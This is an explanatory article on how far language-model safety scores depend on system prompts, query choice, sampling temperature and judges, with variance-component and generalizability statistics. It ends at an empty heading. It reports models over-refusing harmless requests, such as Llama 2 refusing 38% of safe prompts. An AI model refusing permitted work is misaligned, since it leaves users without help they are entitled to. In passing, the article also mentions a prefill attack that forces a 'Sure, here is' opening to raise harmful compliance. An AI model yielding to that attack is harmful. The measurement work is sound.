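# How much of a language model's safety score depends on prompts, queries and random sampling

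## What is a safety score, and what can change it when the model stays the same?

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to text, and a safety score is a number that summarizes how the model behaves on a set of test requests. The most familiar example is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. Developers publish safety scores when they release a model, and researchers use them to rank models. The same model can get a different score if the tester changes the requests, the instructions sent with them, the settings under which the model writes its answers, or the person or program that reads those answers. Yet the score usually appears next to the model's name, as if it were a property of the model alone.

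One of the field's two main safety scores measures how models respond to harmful requests. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tested 56 models on 440 unsafe instructions, ten on each of 44 topics, and reported each model's fulfilment rate, the share of instructions it gave substantial help with. The refusal rate is the remaining share. Fulfilment rates ranged from under 10% for some models to over 90% for others.

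The other score is over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model turns down. It is needed because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful requests but is useless. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe requests that look like unsafe ones, along with 200 unsafe requests for contrast. Meta's Llama 2, run with its original instructions, fully refused 199 of the unsafe requests and partly refused the other one, but it also fully refused 38% of the safe requests. Llama 2 is long out of date, but developers still report both scores together, as Anthropic does in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5.

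### One pair of requests, from input to number

In one XSTest pair, the harmless request is about how to kill a Python process, meaning to stop a running program, and the harmful one is about how to kill a person. To score a model on the test, a tester sends it each request under some set of instructions, lets it write an answer, has a judge label the answer, and averages the labels over all the requests.

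The instructions come first. An operator is a company or person who builds an application on top of a model, and the system prompt is the text that the operator places before the user's message. It can be a single line: for GPT-4, Xie and colleagues used "You are a helpful assistant". Anthropic publishes the much longer one behind its own chat site, claude.ai, which includes a list of features that a user can switch on and a note for cases in which a safeguard has redirected a question from one model to another. Both requests in the pair go in under the same system prompt, and a prompt that stresses safety can tip the harmless one into a refusal. (Without its original system prompt, Llama 2's full refusals of safe requests fell from 38% to 14%.)

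A safety score also depends on which requests, or queries, the test includes, since no test can cover every harmful one. On average, the models in SORRY-Bench fulfilled 9% to 11% of queries in the categories of harassment, sexual crimes and crimes involving children, but 74% to 80% in those of legal advice and promoting religious or ethical beliefs. Including more legal questions would have raised the fulfilment rates of most of these models. The choice of harmless queries also affects the results. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a large audit of safety behaviour, found that a model can look well calibrated on one over-refusal benchmark and over-refuse heavily on another.

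A tester can phrase the same query in different ways. A wording variant is a rephrasing or reformatting that should not change the query's meaning, such as asking for the command that kills a Python process instead of asking how to kill one. Xie and colleagues wrote all their base queries as commands. When they turned the commands into questions, the changes in eight models' fulfilment rates ranged from a 13-point drop to a 2-point rise.

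Next the model writes, and here chance comes in. A model produces its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For each candidate token $i$ it computes a number $z_i$, and it turns these numbers into probabilities by

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that the tester chooses. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that an answer to the harmful query can open in only two ways, with a refusal at $z = 2$ or with compliance at $z = 0$. At temperature 1 the model opens with compliance 12% of the time, at 0.7 about 5% of the time, and at 0.5 about 2%. As the temperature approaches zero the likeliest token always wins, a procedure with the name of greedy decoding.

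A single early token can change the rest of an answer because the model builds on what it has already written. When Xie and colleagues forced five models to begin with "Sure, here is", fulfilment rose by 19 to 58 points. This deliberate attack is much stronger than an unlucky draw of one token, but it suggests how such a draw could lead a model to comply.

A repeat is another answer from the same model to the same input under the same settings. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) had four small open models answer each of 876 harmful queries five times at each temperature, and had another model, the judge, label every answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. At temperature 1, between 13% and 24% of queries received more than one label, depending on the model. At temperature zero, where greedy decoding should give the same answer every time, the figure was 5% to 12%.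 Larsen attributes this remaining variation to rounding differences in the graphics processors and to the judge, which sometimes changed its label when nothing in the answer justified it. For one model, the judge alone caused the label changes in at least 9 of the 81 queries whose labels varied at temperature zero.

Studies give mixed results on whether a higher temperature makes a model less safe on average. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) describes a method that keeps the refusals a model gives under greedy decoding and otherwise samples at high temperature. Compared with plain high-temperature sampling, the method raised refusal of harmful queries by 0.4 to 10.9 points across all models and datasets, so plain sampling was losing some refusals. Xie and colleagues compared temperature 0.7 with greedy decoding on six models and found no consistent direction, with fulfilment under greedy decoding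 between 3 points lower and 5 points higher. In Larsen's data, full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, possibly because some answers had become too incoherent to help anyone. The three studies used different models and temperatures, so each result may be correct for the models and temperatures tested.

The judge comes last. It may be a person, a model or a simple rule that searches for phrases like "I cannot", and it has to decide what to do with answers that fall in between. A model might protest that killing is wrong and then give the command that stops the process. Röttger and colleagues counted this as partial refusal, and for Llama 2 the choice makes a large difference. Human readers found 38% full and 21.6% partial refusals among its answers to safe requests. The phrase-matching rule found 48.4% refusals of either kind, and GPT-4 as judge found 30.4% full refusals. So the over-refusal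 score for one set of 250 answers could be 30% or 60%, or several values in between. (The phrase-matching rule also mistook an answer from another model for a refusal because it began by expressing sorrow about the user's dead hamster.)

Answers to harmful queries can also be hard to grade. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a conversation in which the model declined to name a drug dose for injection and then explained how to make injecting safer. Anthropic deliberately grades strictly, and it flagged many such answers as failures even when they discouraged drug use. Another developer might reasonably have passed them. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, judges disagreed most about borderline answers to harmful requests. The correlation between judges was 0.990 for over-refusal but only 0.356 for harmful compliance on borderline answers.

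### Variance, standard deviation and standard error

Describing how much a score could have differed requires a measure of spread. An answer gets the label 1 if it helps with a harmful request and 0 if it does not. The variance of these labels is their average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance, which is in the same units as the labels. If a share $p$ of the labels are ones, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which is zero when all the labels agree and largest when they split evenly.

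In SORRY-Bench, OpenAI's GPT-4o fulfilled 30% of the instructions. The variance of its labels is therefore 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and their standard deviation, which measures the spread of single answers, is about 0.46. The score is an average of many answers, so it varies much less. Its standard error is the standard deviation it would have over many repetitions of the test. If the 440 queries are treated as independent draws from a larger pool, the standard error is the standard deviation of the labels divided by the square root of the number of queries, 0.46/√440, or about 2.2 percentage points. In roughly 95 out of 100 repetitions with new queries, the score would fall within two standard errors of its long-run value.

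Testers compute this error bar more often than any other, and it is easy to read too much into it. It accounts for variation from the selection of queries and, because each query received one answer, from the random sampling of answers. It does not account for the choice of system prompt or judge, because these were the same for all 440 labels. Using 10,000 queries would reduce the standard error to about half a point, but it would not reduce the system prompt's effect on the score.

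### Fixed and random conditions

The right width for the error bar also depends on what the score is for. A condition, such as the set of queries or the system prompt, is fixed if the tester wants to know only about that one, and random if it stands for many like it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, describes the random case as a test that samples from a universe of possible items, judges and occasions.

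An extreme, invented example shows why the distinction matters. Two models each help with 30% of 440 harmful queries on average. Model A always helps with the same 132 and never with the other 308, while model B has a 30% chance of helping with each query. One run of the test isn't enough to distinguish them, and the usual formula gives both a standard error of 2.2 points. If the same queries are run again, A scores exactly 30% again, while B's score shifts by a couple of points. With new queries, both scores shift. A's standard error is therefore 2.2 points if the queries are a random sample, but zero if they are fixed. Repeating the same queries and averaging the results makes B's score more precise but doesn't change A's.

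Real models lie between the two. In Larsen's experiment, at least three quarters of the queries got the same label all five times, even at temperature 1, so those four models are much closer to A. This consistency also helps explain why Xie and colleagues found that the overall fulfilment rate changed little when they ran their whole test three times on 26 open models. Labels can flip on a fair number of individual queries while the average barely changes, because flips in opposite directions cancel out.

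NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US standards agency, names the two targets separately. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the test's fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance across the wider population of similar questions. The agency worked with capability benchmarks, but the same reasoning applies to safety tests. NIST found that the usual formula gives valid error bars for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy, as with model A. It also found a milder, real example of the contrast between A and B. A set of models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about reading small tables and one about spotting invalid arguments. On the table task, the models answered each question more consistently, and the questions differed more from one another.

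The same choice arises for system prompts, although testers discuss it much less. For the people who run claude.ai, the site's production prompt is a fixed condition, so they only need a score under that prompt. Other developers who build on the model write their own prompts, for example for a coding tool or a pharmacy's help desk, and any prompt in a published test is only a stand-in for theirs. Published scores usually rest on one system prompt or none. Xie and colleagues ran most of their models without one. *RefusalBench* (2026), which scored 18 models on requests from biological research, used a single system prompt in its main test and warned that rates under substantially different prompts might differ.

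Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 is unusual in reporting safety scores both with and without a system prompt. Without one, the model gave a harmless response to 94.67% of harmful requests. With a near-final version of the claude.ai prompt, it did so for 99.53%, while over-refusal rose from zero to 0.34%. The rate of harmful answers therefore fell from about one in 19 to one in 213. Fable 5.1 ranked last of the five Claude models compared without a system prompt, but second of four with the claude.ai prompt, 0.01 percentage points behind the leader. An operator who uses a different prompt can't tell from these figures whether to expect a score near one of these two or outside their range. Most published tests report a score for only one system prompt, which can't show how much scores vary between prompts.

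## How is a score's variance divided among its sources?

A tester can measure how much a safety score varies between system prompts by using a crossed design, in which every query is run under every system prompt and the model is sampled more than once for each pair. A statistical model then splits each answer's label into parts due to the system prompt, the query, their combination and chance. The variance of the whole score can be calculated from the variances of these parts.

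### The parts of a single label

Let $Y_{sqr}$ be the label of repeat $r$ when the model answers query $q$ under system prompt $s$, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a safe answer. The crossed random-effects model is

$$Y_{sqr} = \mu + a_s + b_q + (ab)_{sq} + e_{sqr}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average failure rate over all the system prompts and queries the tester wants to cover. The term $a_s$ is how much system prompt $s$ raises or lowers the failure rate across queries, and $b_q$ is how much query $q$ raises or lowers it across system prompts. A SORRY-Bench query that asks for legal advice would have a large positive $b_q$, since most models comply with such requests.

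The interaction $(ab)_{sq}$ is the effect of a particular pair of system prompt and query beyond the separate effects of each. For example, a system prompt for a pharmacy's help desk might make a model more likely to discuss drug doses without changing how it handles requests for malware. The residual $e_{sqr}$ is the difference between one sampled answer's label and the long-run average for that pair. It includes the random sampling of tokens and any inconsistency in the judge.

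System prompts and queries are both random conditions here, so the model only has to describe how widely their effects spread. If the parts are independent of one another, their variances add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \sigma_s^2 + \sigma_q^2 + \sigma_{sq}^2 + \sigma_e^2$$

Each term on the right is a variance component. Dividing a component by the total gives its share of the response variance, which is the variance of single labels.

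The rest of the calculations use an invented example in which a model fails on 10% of answers, so the total variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The system prompt contributes 0.0018 of this, the query 0.045, the interaction between them 0.018 and repeats 0.0252. The system prompt therefore accounts for 2% of response variance, which looks small enough to ignore.

### From single labels to a score

A score averages the labels over $S$ system prompts, $Q$ queries and $R$ repeats of each pair. The average of $n$ independent draws has $1/n$ of the variance of one draw, so what matters for each part is how many separate draws of it the score contains. There are $S$ draws of the system prompt effect, because all the answers under one system prompt have the same $a_s$ and averaging them leaves it untouched. By the same reasoning there are $Q$ draws of the query effect, $SQ$ of the interaction and $SQR$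 of the repeat noise. The variance of the score is therefore

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{Y}) = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_q^2}{Q} + \frac{\sigma_{sq}^2}{SQ} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{SQR}$$

The number of queries doesn't appear in the first term. A tester who uses one system prompt carries the full $\sigma_s^2$ however many queries the test includes. Dividing each term by the whole gives its share of score variance, which depends on the design of the test. For the invented model, with one system prompt and one repeat, the shares are:

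| Source | Variance component | Share of response variance | Share of score variance, 100 queries | Share of score variance, 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 0.0018 | 2% | 67% | 95% |
| Query | 0.045 | 50% | 17% | 2% |
| Interaction | 0.018 | 20% | 7% | 1% |
| Repeats | 0.0252 | 28% | 9% | 1% |

The system prompt adds 0.0018 to the score's variance in both designs, and its share rises only because the other contributions shrink. Using ten times as many queries lowers the standard error from 5.2 to 4.3 percentage points, but adding even more could not lower it below 4.2.

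A tester who uses only one system prompt can't see any of this, though. The usual formula gives a standard error of 3.0 points for 100 queries and 0.9 for 1,000. If the effects of system prompts follow a bell curve, the resulting 95% interval contains the average over system prompts about 74% of the time with 100 queries and about 33% with 1,000. The larger test has a smaller error on average, but its error bar is much more misleading.

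*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found the same pattern in real data, though the variation came from judges and the wording of their instructions instead of system prompts. Messing had three AI judges score matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, using five wordings of the instructions. Intervals from a single judge and wording contained the average over all judges and wordings about as often as they should with 100 matches, but only 78% of the time with 2,000.

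A percentage of variance is hard to interpret unless the reader knows whether it refers to single labels or to the score. With the values in the table, the system prompt accounts for 2% of the variance of single labels, and the failure rate typically moves by 4.2 points from one system prompt to another. If the system prompt's component were 0.000018, a hundredth of its value in the table, and the other components stayed the same, it would account for 2% of the variance of a score with 100 queries, but the failure rate would typically move by only 0.4 points. By contrast, noise between repeats can look more important in single labels than it is in the score. In Messing's analysis of a safety test, it was a large part of the variance of single labels but under 0.5% of the variance of the average.

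### Intraclass correlations

An intraclass correlation, or ICC, measures how alike two answers are because they belong to the same group. Two answers to the same query under different system prompts have only $b_q$ in common, so their covariance is $\sigma_q^2$. Dividing by the total variance turns this into a correlation. The same steps for two answers under the same system prompt, but to different queries, leave only $\sigma_s^2$ on top:

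$$\mathrm{ICC}_{\text{query}} = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_q^2 + \sigma_{sq}^2 + \sigma_e^2} \qquad \mathrm{ICC}_{\text{system prompt}} = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_q^2 + \sigma_{sq}^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

In the example, these two intraclass correlations (ICCs) are 0.5 and 0.02, equal to the corresponding shares of response variance. Two repeats of the same query under the same system prompt share three variance components, and their correlation is 0.72. An ICC reported without naming its group could be any of these three values.

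A small ICC matters a great deal when the group is large, as medical researchers know from trials that assign whole clinics to a treatment. Martin, Girling and colleagues (2016), in *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials*, studied the records of over 100,000 patients with type 2 diabetes in 430 British general practices. For whether a patient's blood sugar was above a threshold, the ICC for patients of the same practice was 0.026. The variance of an average over $m$ members of one group is larger than it would be for independent people by a factor called the design effect:

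$$1 + (m-1)\,\mathrm{ICC}$$

With 241 patients, the median for these practices, the design effect is about 7. For 100 queries under one system prompt, it is 1 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.98. Multiplying this by 0.0009, the variance of an average of 100 independent labels, gives 0.002682, the same variance as the four-term formula. The 100 answers therefore estimate the score as precisely as about 34 independent answers, each with its own query and system prompt. A thousand answers under one system prompt are equivalent to about 48 independent ones, and adding more cannot raise this above 1/0.02 = 50.

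### How the claim decides which terms count

All four terms belong in the error bar only if the score is meant to hold for new system prompts and new queries. A fixed condition can't vary, so its own effect drops out. The invented model, again with one system prompt and one repeat, has four possible standard errors:

| What the score should hold for | Terms that count | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
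|---|---|---|---|
| This system prompt, these queries | repeats | 1.6 points | 0.5 points |
| This system prompt, queries like these | query, interaction, repeats | 3.0 points | 0.9 points |
| System prompts like this one, these queries | system prompt, interaction, repeats | 4.7 points | 4.3 points |
| System prompts and queries like these | all four | 5.2 points | 4.3 points |

The top two rows correspond to the measures that NIST distinguishes, benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the full report behind NIST's summary, evaluated 22 models on three capability benchmarks. The choice of measure can change how two models compare. NIST notes that on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, some pairs may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized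 accuracy. Both measures are defined by the questions, so a claim about other system prompts requires one of the lower rows.

Some published error bars match the first row, though readers probably assume they cover more. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a capability test in which AI agents work at a command line, gives intervals that include only the variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks. These intervals don't overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing added the variation between tasks and between scaffolds (the software that gives a model its instructions and tools), the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

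Generalizability theory generalizes this reasoning. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in a 1972 book on psychological and educational measurement, where the sources of error were mostly test questions, human raters and testing occasions. A generalizability study estimates the variance components from pilot data. A decision study then puts them into a formula like the one above to predict how precise other designs would be.

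The theory also covers comparisons between models, which need a different error term. If a system prompt raises every model's failure rate by 3 points, the ranking stays the same. A system prompt can change the ranking only if it affects some models more than others, which is called an interaction between model and system prompt. The generalizability coefficient is the variance of the models' long-run averages divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the error that can reorder the models. It ranges from 0, where the ranking is all noise, to 1.

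Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, worked this out for agents on 22 capability benchmarks, where the scaffold plays much the same part as a system prompt. With $n_T$ tasks and $n_A$ scaffolds, the coefficient for ranking models is

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MT}^2/n_T + \sigma_{MA}^2/n_A + \sigma_e^2/(n_T n_A)}$$

where $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance between models, and $\sigma_{MT}^2$ and $\sigma_{MA}^2$ are the interactions of model with task and of model with scaffold. As the number of tasks grows without limit, the coefficient approaches $\sigma_M^2/(\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MA}^2/n_A)$, which is still below 1 if some models gain more than others from a given scaffold. In their projections, infinitely many tasks would have raised the coefficient by at most 0.097. The answer again depended on the claim. When Hardy and colleagues treated each pairing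 of model and scaffold as one fixed system, the coefficients for ranking the systems were 0.94 to 0.99. For ranking the models themselves, they fell to between 0.15 and 0.84. (Nine of the benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds each, so the scaffold components for any one of them are rough.)

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) contains a more extreme case. The paper is about probes, which measure a quantity from a model's internal activity, so its numbers are neither capability scores nor safety scores. The model accounted for 0.8% of the variance in that quantity. The coefficient was 0.018 with one wrapper (the text placed around each test item). Unlimited items would have raised it to only 0.021, while unlimited wrappers would have raised it to 0.541.

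Brain-imaging researchers have had the same problem with the pictures and words they show volunteers. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* points out that many of them routinely compare five stimuli with five others, although most would distrust a comparison between two groups of five people. Similarly, a tester may publish a score from a single system prompt even if they would never publish one from a single query.

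### Estimating the components

The simplest method works with mean squares. To get the mean square for system prompts, a tester takes the average failure rate under each one, squares its distance from the overall average, adds up the squares, divides by $S-1$ and multiplies by $QR$. Even if system prompts had no effect at all, these averages would differ a little because of chance and the interaction. The expected values show how much:

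$$E[MS_s] = \sigma_e^2 + R\sigma_{sq}^2 + QR\,\sigma_s^2$$
$$E[MS_q] = \sigma_e^2 + R\sigma_{sq}^2 + SR\,\sigma_q^2$$
$$E[MS_{sq}] = \sigma_e^2 + R\sigma_{sq}^2$$
$$E[MS_e] = \sigma_e^2$$

The tester sets the observed mean squares equal to these expressions and solves for the components. For example, the system prompt's component is $(MS_s - MS_{sq})/(QR)$. A pilot on the invented model with 5 system prompts, 100 queries and 2 repeats would give, on average, $MS_s$ = 0.4212 and $MS_{sq}$ = 0.0612. Dividing the difference by $QR$ = 200 gives 0.0018, which matches the system prompt's component in the invented model.

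The last two equations show that a pilot needs repeats to separate the interaction from the repeat noise. With one answer per pair there is no $MS_e$, and Stanford AIMS Lab shows that the two components then merge into a single number, here 0.0432. This does no harm for a score that also uses one repeat, because both components have the same divisor. But the tester can't tell whether extra repeats would help, because they would average out only the noise and leave the interaction unchanged.

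Five system prompts are too few to estimate a variance precisely. If their effects follow a bell curve, the estimate would fall between slightly below zero and about 0.0056, three times the true value, in 95% of such pilots. A variance can't be negative, so testers normally replace a negative estimate with zero. The 100 queries barely narrow this range, because it comes from having only five draws of $a_s$.

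Real safety data have the same weakness. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) used mean squares to analyse safety scores for five models under four scaffolds on four benchmarks. Its generalizability coefficient was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879, so the ranking of the models could have been anything from pure noise to quite dependable. The study therefore advised against using a single combined safety index for deployment decisions. It found more definitely that the interaction between model and benchmark made up about 59% of the variance, meaning that models that did well on one safety benchmark often did not do well on another.

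Mean squares work best when every pair has the same number of answers. When some are missing, testers often use restricted maximum likelihood (REML), which finds the variance components that make the observed labels most probable. Ordinary maximum likelihood underestimates the variance among system prompts because it measures their spread around their own average, which always lies closer to them than the true average does. With five system prompts, the estimate is about a fifth too small. REML removes this bias by working with differences between labels, in which the average cancels. For complete data, it normally gives the same answer as mean squares. Messing uses REML through a free software package, with one term for each source and each pair of sources.

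### Yes-or-no labels and log-odds

Safety labels are usually zeros and ones, so the four variance components must sum to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the failure rate. For a model that fails 1% of the time, that sum is 0.0099. The repeat noise also varies between pairs. If a pair has failure probability $P$, its repeats have variance $P(1-P)$, which is zero for queries that the model always refuses. The component $\sigma_e^2$ is the average of $P(1-P)$ over all pairs.

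The additive model still works for the variance of an average, which depends only on the variances of the parts. It describes individual queries less well. A system prompt can't lower the failure rate by 4 points on a query that never fails, so a prompt that makes the model generally safer will lower the failure rate on some queries and not on others. In the additive model, this unevenness counts as interaction between prompts and queries.

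Many statisticians therefore add up the effects on the log-odds scale. The log-odds of a probability $P$ are $\ln(P/(1-P))$, which can be any number. They are 0 when $P$ is 50% and about −2.2 when $P$ is 10%. A generalized linear mixed model adds the effects of system prompt and query in log-odds, then converts the result into a probability. Keller and colleagues recommend such models for AI evaluation. On their benchmarks, the models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, though they require more assumptions.

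Shares of variance on the log-odds scale differ from those in the table above because the noise in a single label has a fixed variance of $\pi^2/3$, about 3.29, whatever the failure rate. In the example, the system prompt's component of 0.0018 at a 10% failure rate corresponds to a variance of about 0.22 in log-odds. Leaving the other sources aside, its log-odds ICC is 0.22/(0.22 + 3.29), or 6%, three times the raw figure of 2%. Martin and colleagues warn against using the log-odds ICC in the design effect, which needs the correlation between the actual zeros and ones. *The coefficient of determination R2 and intra-class correlation coefficient* (Nakagawa, Johnson and Schielzeth, 2017) describes another noise term, which for a single yes-or-no label is $1/(p(1-p))$. At a 10% failure rate that is 11.1, and the ICC is again 2%.

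The raw share also falls as failures become rarer. A log-odds variance of 0.22 between system prompts is about 5% of response variance if the model fails half the time, 2% if it fails 10% of the time and 0.2% if it fails 1% of the time. Two studies could find the same system prompt effect in log-odds but report raw shares that differ by a factor of more than twenty. Switching to log-odds makes less difference for large components. When Messing redid his analysis of the knowledge benchmark MMLU in log-odds, the queries' share of score variance only fell from 72.2% to 71.4%, while the share due to prompt wording rose from 2.7% to 6.1%.

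*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute's framework, also works in log-odds and adds Bayesian estimation. It starts with a prior, a statement of which values are plausible before the test, and updates it with the observed answers. This gives a range of plausible values for every component instead of a single estimate. The models can also be nested, with repeats inside queries, queries inside topics and topics inside domains. Nesting suits a test like SORRY-Bench, which has ten queries per topic, because queries on the same topic aren't really independent draws. Each topic's estimate moves some way towards the overall average, and it moves further when the topic has few answers. This partial pooling is meant to keep estimates stable even with fewer than 20 answers.

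In one demonstration, Luettgau and colleagues estimated an overall capability score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, from 1,257 answers on coding and 6,768 on reasoning. Claude got about 47% right on coding and 84% on reasoning. A plain average of all the answers would be about 78%, close to the reasoning score mainly because the reasoning tests were longer. Their Bayesian model estimated the overall score as midway between the two domain scores, with an interval wide enough to include both. This estimate is appropriate if coding and reasoning represent a wider range of domains.

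Still, a prior can't make up for having only two domains. The prior in this demonstration put 95% of its weight on between-domain standard deviations below 0.2 log-odds, and the two domains' estimates were 1.8 log-odds apart. The prior barely affected the two domain scores because each domain had thousands of answers. But an estimate of the variance between domains would have depended heavily on the prior, as would an estimate of the variance between system prompts based on only two or three prompts.

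### What are system prompts a sample of?

All these methods assume that the conditions in a test are draws from some population. For wording variants, Messing makes the assumption explicit in his framework, which he calls "total evaluation error". It extends the model at the start of this section to judges and temperatures, and it requires wording variants to be exchangeable, so that before seeing the results nobody would have reason to treat one differently from another. In practice the variants must keep the same task or rubric, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and method of scoring. Temperature and the choice of model are fixed in his framework, because testers usually choose them on purpose. (MLCommons, which publishes one of the safety tests he analyses, paid his salary for the work.)

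System prompts from different operators don't meet those conditions because they are meant to give a model different tasks, such as helping with code or answering a pharmacy's customers. Messing himself goes beyond rewording in his analysis of Terminal-Bench, where the variants are scaffolds, each with its own system prompt and tools. System prompts can still count as random draws if the tester names a population, such as all the customer-service applications that run on a certain model, and samples from it. Five paraphrases of "You are a helpful assistant" represent a much narrower population, and the variance between them would probably be too small an estimate for an operator whose prompt runs to several pages.

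Even a large set of prompts can contain few independent draws. The 36 wrappers in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* combined six versions of one part with six of another. Treating them as 36 separate draws gave a generalizability coefficient of 0.629 for the full design, while an analysis that accounted for the combinations gave 0.257. A tester who writes 36 system prompts by pairing six job descriptions with six safety notes would have the same problem.

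Some researchers prefer not to specify a population. *ASSERT* (2026), a procedure for safety audits, reports how the failure rate changes from one set of testing choices to another. It doesn't estimate variance components, although it allows that they could be added where a defensible population exists. This is reasonable for an auditor who has a handful of system prompts and doesn't know how operators' prompts are distributed. The auditor can publish the score under each prompt and the range of those scores, but can't put a standard error on the score that a new operator should expect.

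## How much comes from the choice of queries, and how much from sampling the answer again?

Even with one system prompt, one wording of each query and one judge, a score could have come out differently because the test could have used other queries or the model could have answered the same queries differently. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the first source data noise and the second prediction noise. Prediction noise is the repeat noise in the variance formula. Data noise is the query effect plus its interaction with the system prompt, since a test with only one system prompt can't separate them.

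Running the same test again averages out prediction noise, which comes from randomly sampling answers, but doesn't reduce data noise, which comes from the choice of queries. Reruns therefore help more when prediction noise makes up more of the total. Most studies that measured the two shares used capability benchmarks. There is less evidence on refusals, and it comes from small or older models.

### Measuring each kind of noise

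Let $P_q$ be the probability that the model's answer to query $q$ gets the label 1. The variance of single labels then splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}(P_q) + \mathrm{E}[P_q(1-P_q)]$$

The data variance is how much $P_q$ differs between queries. The prediction variance is the average, over queries, of the variance between repeats.

Wang shows that prediction noise is better measured by running a test several times, computing the variance within each question and averaging the results than by taking the standard deviation of the overall scores, which discards most of the information. In a simulated test with 100 coin-flip questions and five runs, the variance of the per-question estimate is about 500 times smaller, because it averages 100 separate estimates while the standard deviation is computed from only five scores.

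Rerunning the same queries doesn't reveal data noise, so a tester has to estimate it from how much the average label varies between queries. With $K$ answers per query, the variance of those averages also includes $1/K$ of the prediction variance, which the tester must subtract. Wang tested how much this correction matters on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, using 1,000 answers per problem as the truth. With five answers per problem and no subtraction, estimates of the data variance for a difference between two models were off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled problems. More problems don't help, because the unsubtracted prediction variance inflates the estimate by the same amount however many there are.

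Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, worked out the variance of a score with $n$ queries and $k$ answers to each:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{\mu - \mu^2 - \sigma^2}{nk} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

This is the earlier variance formula with the system prompt fixed, where $\mu$ is the long-run score and $\sigma^2$ is the data variance. The first term is the within-query part and the second is the between-query part, which doesn't depend on $k$.

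Zhang and colleagues had four open models answer every question in four capability benchmarks 50 times, at temperature 0.7. For Llama 3.1 8B on MuSR, a reasoning test with 756 questions, the standard error was 1.65 points with one answer per question and 1.00 with 50. With unlimited answers, it would still have been about 0.98.

Their published standard errors also allow a rough calculation of the query ICC, the correlation between two answers to the same query. It is about 0.2 for Ministral 8B on MuSR and about 0.8 for Llama 3.1 70B on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro. Most of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark fall between 0.4 and 0.7, so on these tests the choice of queries and the random sampling of answers usually both matter for a single model's score.

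### What changes when two models answer the same queries

Wang's main finding is that prediction noise is typically the larger of the two, but it applies to differences between models. If models $A$ and $B$ answer the same queries, the variance of the difference between their labels is

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

A set of unusually hard queries lowers both models' scores, so subtracting one score from the other cancels part of the data noise. But the two models' prediction noise adds up, because each model samples its answers independently.

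On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, two models that each solve about half the questions need to differ by 11 points for the gap to be statistically significant if the tester samples one answer per question and doesn't pair the models' answers by question. Pairing them lowers the threshold to about 8 points, and so does averaging over many answers per question without pairing. Doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

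Wang measured the paired noise for more than 100,000 pairs of models. On MATH500, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise. The ratio was about a sixth for two training runs that started from the same checkpoint and were scored on the software-engineering test SWE-bench Verified.

Prediction noise is not necessarily larger than data noise in a single model's score. Wang found that $\mathrm{Beta}(p, 1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's average score, describes the spread of $P_q$ fairly well. Under that distribution, the data variance is $p(1-p)/2$, half of the response variance, so the two noises are equal and the query ICC is 0.5. If two models have the same $P_q$ on every query, the data noise cancels in the difference between their scores, leaving only prediction noise, whose variance doubles to $p(1-p)$.

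The balance also depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, a test about what short programs do, prediction noise was larger at temperature 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. A lower temperature makes a model more likely to repeat the same answer to a question, right or wrong. This makes its success or failure on a given question easier to predict, but its score on a new set of questions would vary about as much as before.

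All of Wang's data come from tests whose questions have correct answers. How far the result applies to refusals depends on whether the same harmful queries are difficult for both models being compared. Models from developers with different standards for what to refuse might share less of their data noise, and pairing would then remove less of it.

### Query ICCs in tests of agents

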